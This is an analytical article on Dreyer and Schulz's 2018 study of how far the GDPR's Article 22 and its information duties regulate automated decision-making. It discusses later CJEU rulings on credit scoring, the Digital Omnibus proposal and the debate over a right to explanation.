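# Stephan Dreyer and Wolfgang Schulz on the GDPR and Automated Decision-Making Systems

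## What the study asked, and how it was published and received

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on handling personal data, has applied since 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. In *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?* (roughly, "What does the GDPR do for automated decision-making systems?"), Dreyer and Schulz (2018) examined how far the new law could contain the risks of algorithmic decision-making (ADM) systems. These systems are software that evaluates people and then makes a decision, forecast or recommendation about them. Dreyer and Schulz concluded that the GDPR partly protects individuals but offers little protection against harm to groups and society.

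The foreword illustrates the problem with a case from the Wall Street Journal. Kyle Behm, a student with bipolar disorder, applied for casual jobs in shops. He had excellent school records and references, yet several companies did not invite him to an interview. A friend who worked at one of them told him he had been rejected because of a psychological test in the online application. The software had screened him out at every company.

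In the foreword, Ralph Müller-Eiselt and Konrad Lischka concede that software has an advantage over a human recruiter because it applies the same logic to every applicant and is not swayed by names or photographs. But it can discriminate just as consistently. Unlike Behm, most rejected applicants never learn why they failed, so they do not complain and the discrimination stays hidden. Müller-Eiselt and Lischka also state, without giving a source, that software evaluates and preselects up to 70 percent of applicants in the United States and Britain.

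Müller-Eiselt and Lischka worked for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private German foundation in Gütersloh. The foundation commissioned the study for "Ethik der Algorithmen" (Ethics of Algorithms), its 2017–2022 project on the social consequences of automated decision-making. In 2018, Wolfgang Schulz was director of the Hans-Bredow-Institut for media research in Hamburg, professor of media law and public law at the University of Hamburg, and a director of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. Stephan Dreyer was senior researcher for media law and media governance at the Hans-Bredow-Institut, where he worked on the protection of minors, data protection and consumer protection.

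The foundation had already published a collection of international cases and several papers on the risks of ADM systems, with proposals for countermeasures. Dreyer and Schulz condensed that material, together with points from the legal debate, into a standard for assessing the law. They asked whether the GDPR, and the version of the German Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) that took effect on the same day, provide legal tools that serve the same purpose as those countermeasures, and where other law would be needed. The standard therefore comes largely from the foundation, which commissioned the study, and is much broader than anything the EU legislator had promised to achieve through data protection.

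### A law about the rights of individuals

The GDPR gives rights to the data subject, the person whom the personal data describe, and places duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller for an ADM system is normally the organisation that uses it, such as a bank or employer. A developer who wrote the software but has no part in its use is not a controller. Public bodies called supervisory authorities enforce the law, and they can demand information and enter premises. For risky processing, Article 35 requires the controller to draw up a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the dangers to people's rights and the measures to address those dangers.

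The GDPR focuses on the individual. Its purpose under Article 1 is to protect the fundamental rights and freedoms of natural persons, above all their right to the protection of personal data, which Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. The GDPR also relies on data subjects to protect themselves, which they can do better the more they know about who wants to process which data and for what purpose.

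German lawyers describe data protection as a *Vorfeldrecht*, a law that intervenes at an early stage. It restricts the handling of data partly to protect privacy and autonomy, and partly to prevent later damage to other rights, such as freedom of religion or opinion. But Dreyer and Schulz warn that the GDPR remains centred on Article 8 of the Charter, and that one cannot assume it protects every other right according to its rank. Some rights, such as freedom of information, can even conflict with data protection.

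### Risks, interests and countermeasures

The study's second chapter sorts the risks of ADM systems by the point at which they arise. In the design phase, developers have to turn a social concept, such as reliability in an employer's test, into something a computer can measure. They may choose a poor measure, an unsuitable mathematical model or the wrong data, and they may put quick efficiency gains ahead of whether the system is socially appropriate. They may also misjudge its likely consequences. Even a sound forecast of those consequences loses its value once somebody uses the software in a field it was not designed for, so Dreyer and Schulz want a new impact assessment for every new area of use.

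The implementation phase begins when an organisation starts using the system under real conditions. If the training data is a skewed selection, the system can learn that bias and then reinforce it. Statistical methods also tend to serve unusual people badly, because the calculation does not capture what is particular about their case. Some systems are black boxes, and people feel powerless when a machine sorts them into categories by rules they cannot see. Organisations may pass results on to third parties who use them for another purpose. Where software selects news and other media content, a few platforms can gain power over public opinion.

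In the impact phase, problems come from the system's effects on society, including unforeseen interactions. The paper's most distinctive example is the algorithmic monoculture. If one system or decision method dominates a field, it crowds out approaches that might be better, and anyone it rejects is rejected everywhere. Behm's experience comes close to this, since an unsuitable test used by only one shop would have kept him from only one job.

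Against these dangers Dreyer and Schulz set five countermeasures:

- transparency, meaning the disclosure of information about the system and its use;
- explainability of the individual decision;
- verifiability, the possibility of checking a decision or the whole procedure;
- correctability, the possibility of putting either of them right;
- system diversity, the use of several different ADM systems in one field.

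Transparency is especially important because the next three measures require knowledge of the system. Dreyer and Schulz remark that people often treat it as a universal remedy. By itself, it lets a person decide more freely about her own data, but for most other purposes it is a means, and someone still has to do the checking and correcting. In their conclusion, Dreyer and Schulz name only transparency, verifiability and correctability as the central measures.

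The countermeasures protect interests at three levels. For individuals, these are freedom of action, personality rights (the German legal term for a person's claim to respect for identity and private life) and fair treatment. For groups, such as people with a mental illness, the main interest is freedom from discrimination. For society, it is pluralism. Explaining, checking and correcting one decision helps one person, but discriminatory systems usually affect whole sections of the population, so protecting a group requires someone to examine and repair the procedure itself. A diversity of systems matters most for pluralism and for social participation, the chance to take part in work, education and public life.

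Dreyer and Schulz acknowledge that their three levels overlap. Participation can suffer on all three, and discrimination hurts both the person and the group, so they do not assign either interest to a single level. They also classify fairness inconsistently, as an individual interest in the second chapter and as a group-related or societal one in the summary. The study's main conclusion therefore does not mean that discrimination belongs entirely among the interests that the GDPR neglects. An applicant who successfully contests her rejection has defended her own interest in equal treatment. Her file may contain enough evidence to correct her case, but finding a pattern across thousands of applicants requires examining the whole system.

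Dreyer and Schulz also divide the list by legal status. Autonomy, personality rights and non-discrimination are already guaranteed by national, European or international law. Many people share and debate the values of fairness, participation and diversity, but no legal rule backs them. This difference affects whether the state has a duty to act or only a political choice.

### From processing data to deciding about people

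Data protection law traditionally governs who may collect data, for what purpose, and how long they may keep it. Article 22 applies later, to the effect of a decision on a person. An employer may obtain an applicant's test answers lawfully, store them securely and delete them on time, and still reject the applicant for a bad reason. As Müller-Eiselt and Lischka write in the foreword, lawful processing does not guarantee the quality of the conclusions that software derives from the data.

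Dreyer and Schulz find this shift remarkable. In their reading, the EU legislator used the classic instruments of data protection for quite different purposes without examining whether they work for those purposes. Neither the legislative debates nor the legal commentaries had covered the change systematically, and some writers used "data processing" and "automated decision" as synonyms.

Under the GDPR's general rule in Article 7, a data subject consents to the processing of her data, while Article 22 refers to consent to the decision. Dreyer and Schulz infer that a person who agrees to a fully automated decision must expressly consent to both. With a decision support system, where a human makes the final decision on the software's recommendation, consent to the processing would be enough.

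This is an observation about the structure of the law. Dreyer and Schulz established that the legislator relied on old instruments, information duties and consent, for a new task without knowing whether they lead to better decisions. They did not measure this themselves, so they have not shown that the instruments fail at that task.

### Editions and summaries

The Bertelsmann Stiftung published the German text in April 2018 as a working paper under a free licence, and invited additions and criticism. The GDPR did not yet apply then, and no court had interpreted Article 22, so Dreyer and Schulz worked from commentaries and journal articles. They expected this literature to shape later rulings and warned that, until courts ruled, the law's vague terms would leave controllers and data subjects uncertain.

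Older case law was of little help because comparable rules in the EU's earlier data protection directive and the old BDSG had hardly come up in practice. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a scholarly introduction to the law, likewise calls the directive's provision a "dead letter". The study's readings of particular phrases are therefore forecasts of what courts would hold, and its age matters more than it would for a commentary on settled law.

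The German volume includes a two-page executive summary in English, which gave readers without German the main findings before the full translation appeared on 24 January 2019. Dreyer and Schulz's *The General Data Protection Regulation and Automated Decision-making: Will it deliver?* (2019) is a free 50-page PDF, published as Discussion Paper Ethics of Algorithms #5.

On 3 June 2019 Dreyer and Schulz published a shorter account in a symposium on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. *The GDPR and algorithmic decision-making* (2019) follows the executive summary closely, often word for word. It adds a brief outline of the dispute over what controllers must disclose about the "logic involved" in a decision, and closes with the point that the GDPR has limited potential as a model for global standards that protect groups and society, because it concentrates on individual rights.

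HIIG (2018) announced the study on 17 April in a short notice that called the GDPR "an important, but not sufficient step" towards regulating automated decisions. The Hans-Bredow-Institut published a longer, undated notice, *General Data Protection Regulation Falls Short of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, in which Schulz calls the regulation "blind to the incorrect evaluation or systematic discrimination of entire groups". The notice also says that unsuccessful applicants can find out which of their data were decisive. This goes further than the study's own summary, which says they can get information about the "basic mechanisms" of the processing and the decision.

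The launch text for the English edition, reframetech's *Monitoring algorithmic systems will need more than the EU's GDPR* (2019), contains a worse error. The text, which the Bertelsmann Stiftung also published on its own site, says that the GDPR does not apply when a human makes the final decision with the support of an algorithmic system. Dreyer and Schulz say only that the special rules on automated decisions do not apply in that case, and that the controller must still follow the GDPR's general requirements. The launch text therefore makes the gap in the law seem far larger than Dreyer and Schulz think it is.

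### Reception

There is little documented discussion or use of the study outside the institutions that commissioned it or employed Dreyer and Schulz, either in the press in 2018 or in policy reports and legal scholarship up to 2026. The clearest outside mention is an entry for *The General Data Protection Regulation and Automated Decision-making* (2019) in European Sources Online, a catalogue of material on the EU. The entry reproduces an abstract and contains no assessment of the argument.

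That later abstract corrects the first English summary, from 2018, which described the GDPR's own "room for manoeuvre" with ADM systems as "quite restricted". The abstract instead applies the restriction to the scope of Article 22, which is more accurate and would have prevented the error in the launch text.

AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* (2019), a more prominent report published in the same month as the English edition, reached similar conclusions. It surveyed automated decision-making in twelve EU countries and at EU level, and advised policymakers not to look only to data protection for ideas. It described an emerging consensus that Article 22 has a rather limited reach and that data protection alone cannot regulate some uses. Its example is predictive policing, which can bring heavy patrols to a neighbourhood without anyone processing personal data. The recommendation does not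 credit Dreyer and Schulz, but the Bertelsmann Stiftung cooperated on the report, and Müller-Eiselt, who had co-written the foreword to their study, also co-wrote the introduction to *Automating Society*.

Agreement of this kind would not prove influence either, because others had already made the same diagnosis. *Enslaving the Algorithm*, an article from March 2018, observed that data protection law rests on "individualistic human rights" and deals poorly with effects on groups. It gave the example of online advertising, where a single advert may matter little to the person who sees it, but such decisions together burden a whole class of people.

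## Which automated decisions Article 22 prohibits

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A credit agency computes a score that predicts whether she will repay, a bank employee looks at the score, and the bank refuses the loan. Whether Article 22 protects her depends on which step counts as the decision and who took it. Dreyer and Schulz answered such questions in 2018 without any case law. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on almost exactly this case in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the credit agency. The judgment contradicted part of their reading and confirmed much of the rest.

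### A right that works as a prohibition

Article 22(1) gives the data subject a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Dreyer and Schulz read this as a prohibition that applies even if she does not object. Taken literally, the wording could also mean that a bank may automate its refusals until a customer objects. They reject that reading because paragraph 2 lists exceptions and paragraph 3 sets requirements for systems exempt from paragraph 1, which is how legislators structure a prohibition.

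Whether Article 22 is a prohibition or only a right to object matters most to people who do not know that a decision about them was automated. An applicant who thinks a bank clerk turned her down has no reason to object to automated decision-making, but a prohibition would bind the bank even if she never complained. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, also read Article 22 as a prohibition in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018). It added that recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, lists cases in which such decisions "should be allowed", which implies that they are not allowed generally.

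National authorities read the article the same way, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, a survey of more than 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents from before the SCHUFA case. The CJEU then settled the point in SCHUFA, holding that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle", which can be breached even if no individual invokes it.

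### Decisions without a human

The prohibition covers only decisions based on personal data. The GDPR does not apply at all to data that are anonymous or never related to a person. A named loan applicant's score is clearly personal data.

The requirement that the decision be solely automated excludes far more. Dreyer and Schulz read the ban as not covering decision support systems, provided the human who takes the final decision does more than sign off on the recommendation. She must be free in practice to decide against it, and the supervisory authority can check whether she is. The Article 29 Working Party likewise required that the human have the authority and competence to change the result and consider all the relevant data. The Future of Privacy Forum found that regulators and courts have tested this by looking at reporting lines and staff training.

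Dreyer and Schulz doubted that the rule could account for the variety of real workplaces, where people often carry out a recommendation without questioning it, sometimes without noticing. They also left open when a step in a longer process legally counts as a "decision".

Their worry still applies. Neiling, the data protection officer of the Technical University of Berlin, suggests in conference slides (*Automatisierte Entscheidungsfindungen und ihre datenschutzrechtlichen Grenzen*, 2025) that organisations whose system fails the Article 22 check could use it as decision support instead, since Article 22 then no longer applies. Neiling also warns that people often trust the computer and readily adopt its suggestions.

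Dreyer and Schulz add one more limit, without a source or an argument. They write that a system is not an ADM system within the meaning of Article 22 if someone other than its user processes the data. The Working Party had taken a different position two months earlier. In its example, a data broker compiles profiles and passes them to another company, which uses them for automated decisions. That company is subject to Article 22, and so is the broker if its own processing meets the threshold.

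On the 2018 reading, Article 22 offers the loan applicant little protection. The bank's refusal counts as a human decision unless its employee had no real freedom to depart from the score. The agency can argue that it only supplied a number. The extra limit also excludes the case from Article 22, because the agency, not the bank, processed the data behind the score.

The rest of data protection law would still apply to her. This contradicts the Bertelsmann Stiftung's English launch notice, which uses the granting of credit as its example of a human decision to which the GDPR "does not apply". The bank and the agency both still need a lawful basis for processing her data, and they must keep the data accurate and give her access to it. She can also demand correction or erasure, and the Article 29 Working Party considers that these rights cover the score itself as well as the data used to produce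 it.

### How serious the effect must be

A decision has legal effects if it changes a person's legal position, for example when an authority denies her a benefit she is legally entitled to. According to Dreyer and Schulz, refusing a loan has no legal effect, because private parties may choose with whom they contract and the applicant has the same rights as before. Approving a loan does have one, because it makes the applicant party to a contract. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers decisions that bring a person only advantages. Dreyer and Schulz lean towards including them, since the controller has to process the data before anyone knows how the decision will turn out.

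The refusal therefore has to qualify under the other alternative, as something that "similarly significantly affects" her. Dreyer and Schulz include cases where a company refuses a contract altogether or offers it only on worse terms, such as a higher price. Whether an effect is significant depends on the economic or practical importance of the matter and how long the effect lasts, and mere annoyance is not enough. The loan refusal clearly qualifies, because the automatic refusal of an online credit application is an example in recital 71. It is less clear that a surcharge qualifies, because the Article 29 Working Party's example is prices so high that they effectively bar someone from the goods.

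Targeted advertising is a borderline case too. Dreyer and Schulz think that choosing adverts based on a profile can have a significant effect. The Working Party thinks it usually does not, and gives the example of a fashion retailer that advertises to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. But it thinks the effect can be significant when a company regularly shows adverts for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty, who may take the loans and get further into debt.

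The harm in that last example comes partly from repetition, which Dreyer and Schulz say the usual test can miss because it looks at one decision at a time. If many systems built for the same purpose keep judging a person in the same way, each decision may be trivial while together they restrict her considerably. They think such a series could also come under review, because the GDPR aims to protect fundamental rights in general, including the right not to suffer discrimination. But they expected lawyers to keep arguing case by case until the courts defined more precisely which effects are serious enough. The SCHUFA judgment did not do so, because a single refused loan was serious enough.

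### The exceptions

Article 22(2) permits a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a statute authorises it, or if the data subject has explicitly consented.

The contract exception applies where the decision is necessary to conclude or perform a contract between the data subject and a controller. It largely removes the protection that the prohibition provides. Online credit decisions are among the legislator's main examples of what Article 22 covers, but they are also obvious candidates for this exception. Dreyer and Schulz object that the stronger party usually drafts the contract. A bank can define the contract's purpose so that automation appears necessary, and so qualify for the exception.

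Dreyer and Schulz say that courts can review whether automation is necessary. The bank's reasons must make sense to an outsider and relate specifically to automation, for instance because the decision has to combine many separate factors on the basis of statistical experience. For some lawyers, it is enough that both sides want a quick contract. Dreyer and Schulz reject this because the customer's wishes fall under the consent exception. The Article 29 Working Party was stricter still, holding that automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. Yet it accepted that large quantities of data can make routine human involvement impractical, and any large online lender can make that argument.

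The statutory exception lets EU or national law authorise automated decisions, provided that law also protects the data subject's rights. Germany used this exception for insurance in section 37 BDSG. An insurer may decide a claim automatically if the decision grants what the person asked for. It may also refuse part of a claim automatically where binding fee schedules for medical treatment determine the result, but the person can then state her case and contest the decision. Dreyer and Schulz describe this rule without criticising it. National statutes caused difficulty later, over the German rule on scoring.

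Dreyer and Schulz expected consent to be the most important exception in practice. In their view, it turns the ban into a ban subject to consent, because a controller who obtains valid consent no longer has to show that automation is necessary. With consent, automated decisions can even use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which Article 22(4) otherwise excludes.

Consent must be voluntary, informed and unambiguous, the controller must be able to prove it, and the person can withdraw it. A company that switches existing customers to fully automated decisions has to ask for their consent again. Dreyer and Schulz could not say whether the word "explicit" requires a second declaration, or what happens if someone withdraws consent after the company has collected her data but before the software decides. Their main objection is that if no lender offers a human decision,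 the applicant can only agree or go without a loan, so requiring her consent does little to protect her.

### The right to human intervention

When a controller relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires safeguards that at least let the data subject obtain human intervention, put her point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards do not make the automated decision unlawful or suspend it. Although the provision uses the word "right", the scholars whom Dreyer and Schulz follow interpreted it as a duty on the controller to design the procedure so that a human is available, not as a claim that the individual could enforce in court.

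Human intervention is meaningful only if the person has the discretion to reassess the case and reverse the result. In complex cases, she must also know the factors from which the software derived that result. A bank employee who sees only a score may be free to overrule it, but she cannot tell whether it rests on a bill recorded as unpaid that the applicant has in fact paid.

Lawyers also disagree about who may ask for a human to review an automated decision. Article 22(3) does not limit this right to particular people. According to Dreyer and Schulz, however, Martini and Nink argued in a 2017 article that it belongs only to people with unusual circumstances that a standard procedure misses. If everyone had the right, the argument goes, every automated decision would be open to human review and the exceptions in paragraph 2 would serve no purpose. This is not compelling, because a bank that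 must review some refusals on request may still decide every application automatically in the first place.

Dreyer and Schulz criticise a version of the restriction that makes the applicant give reasons for her request, though they do not reject the restriction outright. To give reasons, she needs to know how the system treated her, and the information she receives is too general to show this. She could then only complain to the supervisory authority. Dreyer and Schulz suggest that the controller should instead have to provide enough information for a neutral third party to recognise an unusual case.

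An applicant who gets her review can demand only a new decision, and the employee may consider her explanation, look at the file and refuse again. Dreyer and Schulz still see the review as a central protection for individuals, although they could not predict how many systems it would cover.

### What the SCHUFA judgment changed

A woman identified in court papers as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its contractual partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden,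 which referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's defence, which matched the 2018 reading. It held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability value. The calculation was automatic, and it affected the applicant significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". So computing the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

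The Court's main reason was that the alternative reading would leave a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for a decision, the agency would escape Article 22 even though its score almost determined the outcome. The bank might be subject to the article, but it could not explain the score because it generally does not have the information needed to do so.

This overturns Dreyer and Schulz's exclusion of systems in which someone other than the user processes the data. It also overturns the general proposition that a system escapes Article 22 if it only prepares a decision that a human later takes, so the agency is no longer exempt just because a bank employee makes the final decision.

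Other parts of Dreyer and Schulz's account still hold. They had identified the meaning of "decision" as an open question, and it became the central question in the case. Their view that a refused contract has no legal effects also stands, since the Court found only that the score affected the applicant "at the very least" significantly. Decision support also remains a separate category, because a lender that treats the score as one factor among several, and often departs from it, does not draw strongly on it. The Court did not define "strongly", however, so the border is still uncertain. The Court's argument about the gap also concerned a case with three parties. Where an employer's own staff follow its software, the question is still whether they were really free to decide otherwise.

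As a result, SCHUFA's scoring is unlawful where lenders draw strongly on it, unless an exception applies. The contract exception fits awkwardly because the applicant wants a contract with the bank, not with SCHUFA. Consent is problematic because an applicant who refuses it gets no loan. That left the statutory exception, and the Wiesbaden court saw section 31 BDSG as the only possible basis for it.

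Section 31 permits the use of scores about future behaviour if they are based on a scientifically recognised statistical method and demonstrably relevant data, and not on addresses alone. It also limits which unpaid debts may count. But it regulates only how companies use a score, not how an agency produces one. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the section was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that court to decide, but added that such a national law must satisfy the GDPR's general principles and cannot fix in advance how to balance the agency's interests against the individual's. In February 2024 the German government proposed replacing section 31 with a section 37a on scoring, but the Bundestag did not pass the bill before its term ended.

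Article 22(3) requires human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or consent, but in the same judgment the CJEU read recital 71 as also requiring it for decisions authorised by national statutes. The agency would then have to offer the loan applicant a review by someone who can see the factors behind the score. That person could correct the score but not grant the loan.

### The proposed rewording

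On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects may be based solely on automated processing only in the three cases that are already exceptions. Because of the word "only", such decisions would remain prohibited in all other cases.

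The more important change is that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could also have taken it. A bank would no longer have to explain why its employees could not assess loan applications themselves, and the Article 29 Working Party's stricter test would lose most of its force. Dreyer and Schulz warned about controllers drafting contracts so that automated decisions count as necessary, and the new wording would make this easier. It would not reverse the SCHUFA judgment, because it does not change the concept of a decision.

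The proposal is not law, so Article 22 still applies in the wording that Dreyer and Schulz analysed. In March, the digital rights network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first compromise text in the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22. After further drafts, the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Members of the European Parliament had tabled over 1,000 amendments to the package's data protection and ePrivacy provisions, by the count in noyb's *Ranking*. Parliament and Council still have to agree on a common text. On 19 November 2026, a coalition that includes the French human rights league LDH was still appealing to them not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification, in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition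 lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

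## What people must be told about an automated decision

A person who wants to contest an automated decision has to know how the software reached it. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the controller to inform her in advance, and Article 15 lets her ask for information afterwards. For automated decisions, all three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. The GDPR does not define the phrase. Dreyer and Schulz argue that it covers different things before and after the decision, because beforehand there is no result to explain.

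### The notice in advance

Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person herself, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Either way, the notice must state the controller's identity, the purposes and legal basis of the processing, the storage period and any recipients. It must also set out her rights, including the right to complain to the supervisory authority. Article 12 requires clear and plain language, and Dreyer and Schulz judge clarity by the average recipient in the particular context.

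A controller that uses an automated decision-making system covered by Article 22 must disclose this even when it relies on a contract rather than consent. If it relies on consent, it must give the person the same information before she agrees, or her consent is not informed. On the 2018 reading, however, Article 22 does not cover software that only recommends candidates to a recruiter, so an employer need not mention such software specifically. The GDPR requires information about the logic "at least in those cases", which suggests a minimum, but Dreyer and Schulz do not discuss these words.

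Dreyer and Schulz see two purposes in the notice. A person who knows that a decision will be automated can refuse to be the object of it at all, which they connect with human dignity. Knowing how the decision will be made also helps her judge what the use of her data means for her.

### Three readings of "logic involved"

In 2018 lawyers disagreed about how much the notice had to contain. Some thought the controller had to disclose the source code. Others inferred that controllers could use only systems that can be explained. A more cautious group, concerned about business secrets, thought abstract information about methods and criteria was enough. Even this went beyond earlier German law. In a ruling on credit scoring published in 2014, the Federal Court of Justice had held that people could find out which data a company had processed about them, but not the model behind the score.

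Dreyer and Schulz begin by noting that a controller can describe only the system as a whole before it has collected any data. The recitals offer little help, since recital 71 mentions an explanation only for a decision already taken and recital 60 does not specify what the advance notice must contain. Dreyer and Schulz conclude that the notice must describe how the system processes data and evaluates people, which concepts and calculation models it uses, which decisions it can make, and which results lead to which decision. That is more than a list of criteria but much less than source code. An applicant should be able to estimate which of her data may count and decide whether she still wants to submit, say, a reference from a religious charity.

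The controller and the manufacturer have a legally protected interest in secrecy, which limits how detailed the information must be. Dreyer and Schulz base this interest on the Charter's guarantees of occupational freedom, freedom to conduct a business and property. The information must also be simple enough for an average recipient to understand. A mathematical description of the system would be precise, but it would not be meaningful to most people because they could not follow it.

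Secrecy and comprehensibility both push the controller towards saying less, but the information must still be "meaningful". A notice that the company "uses statistical methods to assess suitability" gives away no secrets and is easy to read, but an applicant learns almost nothing from it. Dreyer and Schulz expect the controller to find a middle way, and they leave authorities and courts considerable discretion in reviewing it. They assume that the need for comprehensibility limits detail. But a controller could write a short text for everyone and attach a technical description for those who want one, in which case only secrecy would limit the detail.

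Sections 32 and 33 BDSG also release German public bodies from the duty to inform if the notice would endanger public security or the proper performance of certain public tasks. Dreyer and Schulz think these exceptions do not match the ones the GDPR permits, or are at least too vague.

### An explanation without a justification

Article 15(1)(h) repeats the wording of the rule on advance notice, but the person can now ask about her own case. Dreyer and Schulz conclude that the controller must explain the decision model and how the system works, using the categories of data processed, and must tell her how much weight each factor had in her case. The controller does not have to justify the weights or the decision.

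Suppose an employer's software rejects every applicant who scores below 60 out of 100, with no human involved. Qualifications count for 40 percent of the score, a test for 30 percent and continuity of employment for 30 percent. One applicant gets 80 points for her qualifications, 70 for the test and 10 for continuity, because she did not work for three years. Her total is 32 + 21 + 3 = 56, so the software rejects her.

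| | What the applicant can learn |
|---|---|
| Notice in advance | Software will decide alone, on the basis of qualifications, a test and employment history, and will reject low scores |
| Explanation afterwards | Continuity counted for 30 percent, and her low value there brought her total to 56 |
| Justification | Why a gap in employment should predict poor work, and why it deserves 30 percent |

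Dreyer and Schulz read the GDPR as requiring the employer to give her the first two but not the third. The explanation is still useful. If the software mistook a period of self-employment for a gap, she can have the data corrected and contest the result. If the gap was parental leave, she has a reason to suspect discrimination. But she cannot use Article 15 to make the employer justify its view that gaps matter.

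Dreyer and Schulz argue from the purpose of the law that Article 15 provides information about how a decision is made, not a justification of it. Scholars who read a duty to justify into the article wanted to hold controllers to account for faulty or discriminatory decisions. Dreyer and Schulz object that these scholars had not examined whether giving reasons to one person on request would achieve that. The reasons would have to be simple enough for that person to understand, so they would usually be too shallow to expose a mistaken assumption in the model. They also wouldn't show how the system treats similar applicants.

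This does not settle the matter, because even such limited reasons may help an applicant contest her own rejection under Article 22(3). The GDPR's wording supports Dreyer and Schulz better, since a right to information about the logic of a decision does not obviously include a right to have that logic justified. Later in the study they add that private parties may in principle decide irrationally, as long as they respect anti-discrimination law. If the logic had to be justified, an employer who need not justify a recruiter's hunch would have to justify a decision made by software.

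Public authorities do have to give reasons, but this duty comes from the rule of law rather than data protection. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated administrative decisions if a legal provision permits them and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. Section 39 generally requires the authority to state the essential factual and legal reasons. It can omit them, for instance, when it grants an application without affecting anyone else's rights, or when the circumstances of an automated decision do not call for reasons.

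The right of access also means that a controller has to keep all the data that mattered to a decision, even data it would otherwise have deleted, so that it can answer a later request. Data protection lawyers dislike this. Some writers therefore wanted to let controllers limit how long they store the data, after which they could answer a request only in part or not at all.

### The dispute over a "right to explanation"

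Dreyer and Schulz joined an international debate over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. Goodman and Flaxman (2016) read it as granting one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that Articles 13 to 15 grant only a limited "right to be informed". Malgieri and Comandé (2017) argued that controllers may use only "legible" systems, meaning explainable ones. Selbst and Powles (2017) argued that a right to meaningful information about the logic involved is a right to explanation, whatever it is called.

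German commentators were just as divided about Article 15. According to Dreyer and Schulz, Gola limited it to the processed data and formal details, Ernst wanted records of the criteria, and Bäcker added the results of the evaluation.

Dreyer and Schulz translate "right to explanation" as a right to *Begründung*, the German word for giving reasons, which makes their position easy to misread. When they reject such a right, they sound like Wachter and colleagues, but they think a person is entitled to know the weights in her own case, which goes well beyond a right to be informed about the system. They also cite Wachter and colleagues for the view that Article 15 covers explanations of the individual case, although Wachter and colleagues argue against a right to such explanations.

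The study is not entirely consistent about the weights either. According to its fifth chapter, the information duties, including the duty to answer an access request, do not cover "deeper" decision parameters and weightings. The two chapters agree only if the person may learn how much a factor counted in her own case, but not how the whole model weights its factors. In a simple points system like the employer's, both are the same information.

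### When information makes a difference

Disclosure protects a person's autonomy only if the information is available and she notices it, understands it, judges it relevant by her own values, and acts on it. Dreyer and Schulz adapt this sequence from work by Weil and colleagues (2006) on disclosure rules. The GDPR can enforce availability and, by requiring plain language, help with understanding, but the other steps depend on the person and her situation.

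Drawing on behavioural economics, Dreyer and Schulz point out that people can be tired, distracted or unable to foresee what a decision will mean for them. Even someone who understands the notice may have no real choice, because a few companies dominate the market or switching providers is too hard. The law nevertheless assumes that people weigh the information and decide rationally. Edwards and Veale (2017) called the belief that transparency gives people control the "transparency fallacy", and Dreyer and Schulz use the term to argue that information duties do not automatically protect fundamental rights in practice. But they say that if "logic involved" meant that controllers could use only explainable systems, the rule would improve the systems whether or not anyone read the notice.

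Dreyer and Schulz offer no data on how people respond to notices about automated decisions, so the chain shows where disclosure can fail but not how often it does. It is also a stronger objection to advance notice than to the right of access. An applicant who asks why the software rejected her has already noticed the decision and found it important, so her difficulty is getting a true and usable answer.

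### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Court of Justice considered that difficulty in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a contract with a woman identified as CK, at 10 euros a month, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic involved. The company invoked trade secrecy and went to court. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company because it had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". That ruling became final, but the company gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, considered the company's duty fulfilled. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative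 Court found clear indications that the company's information was false, since it showed her to have very good credit standing.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court said CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

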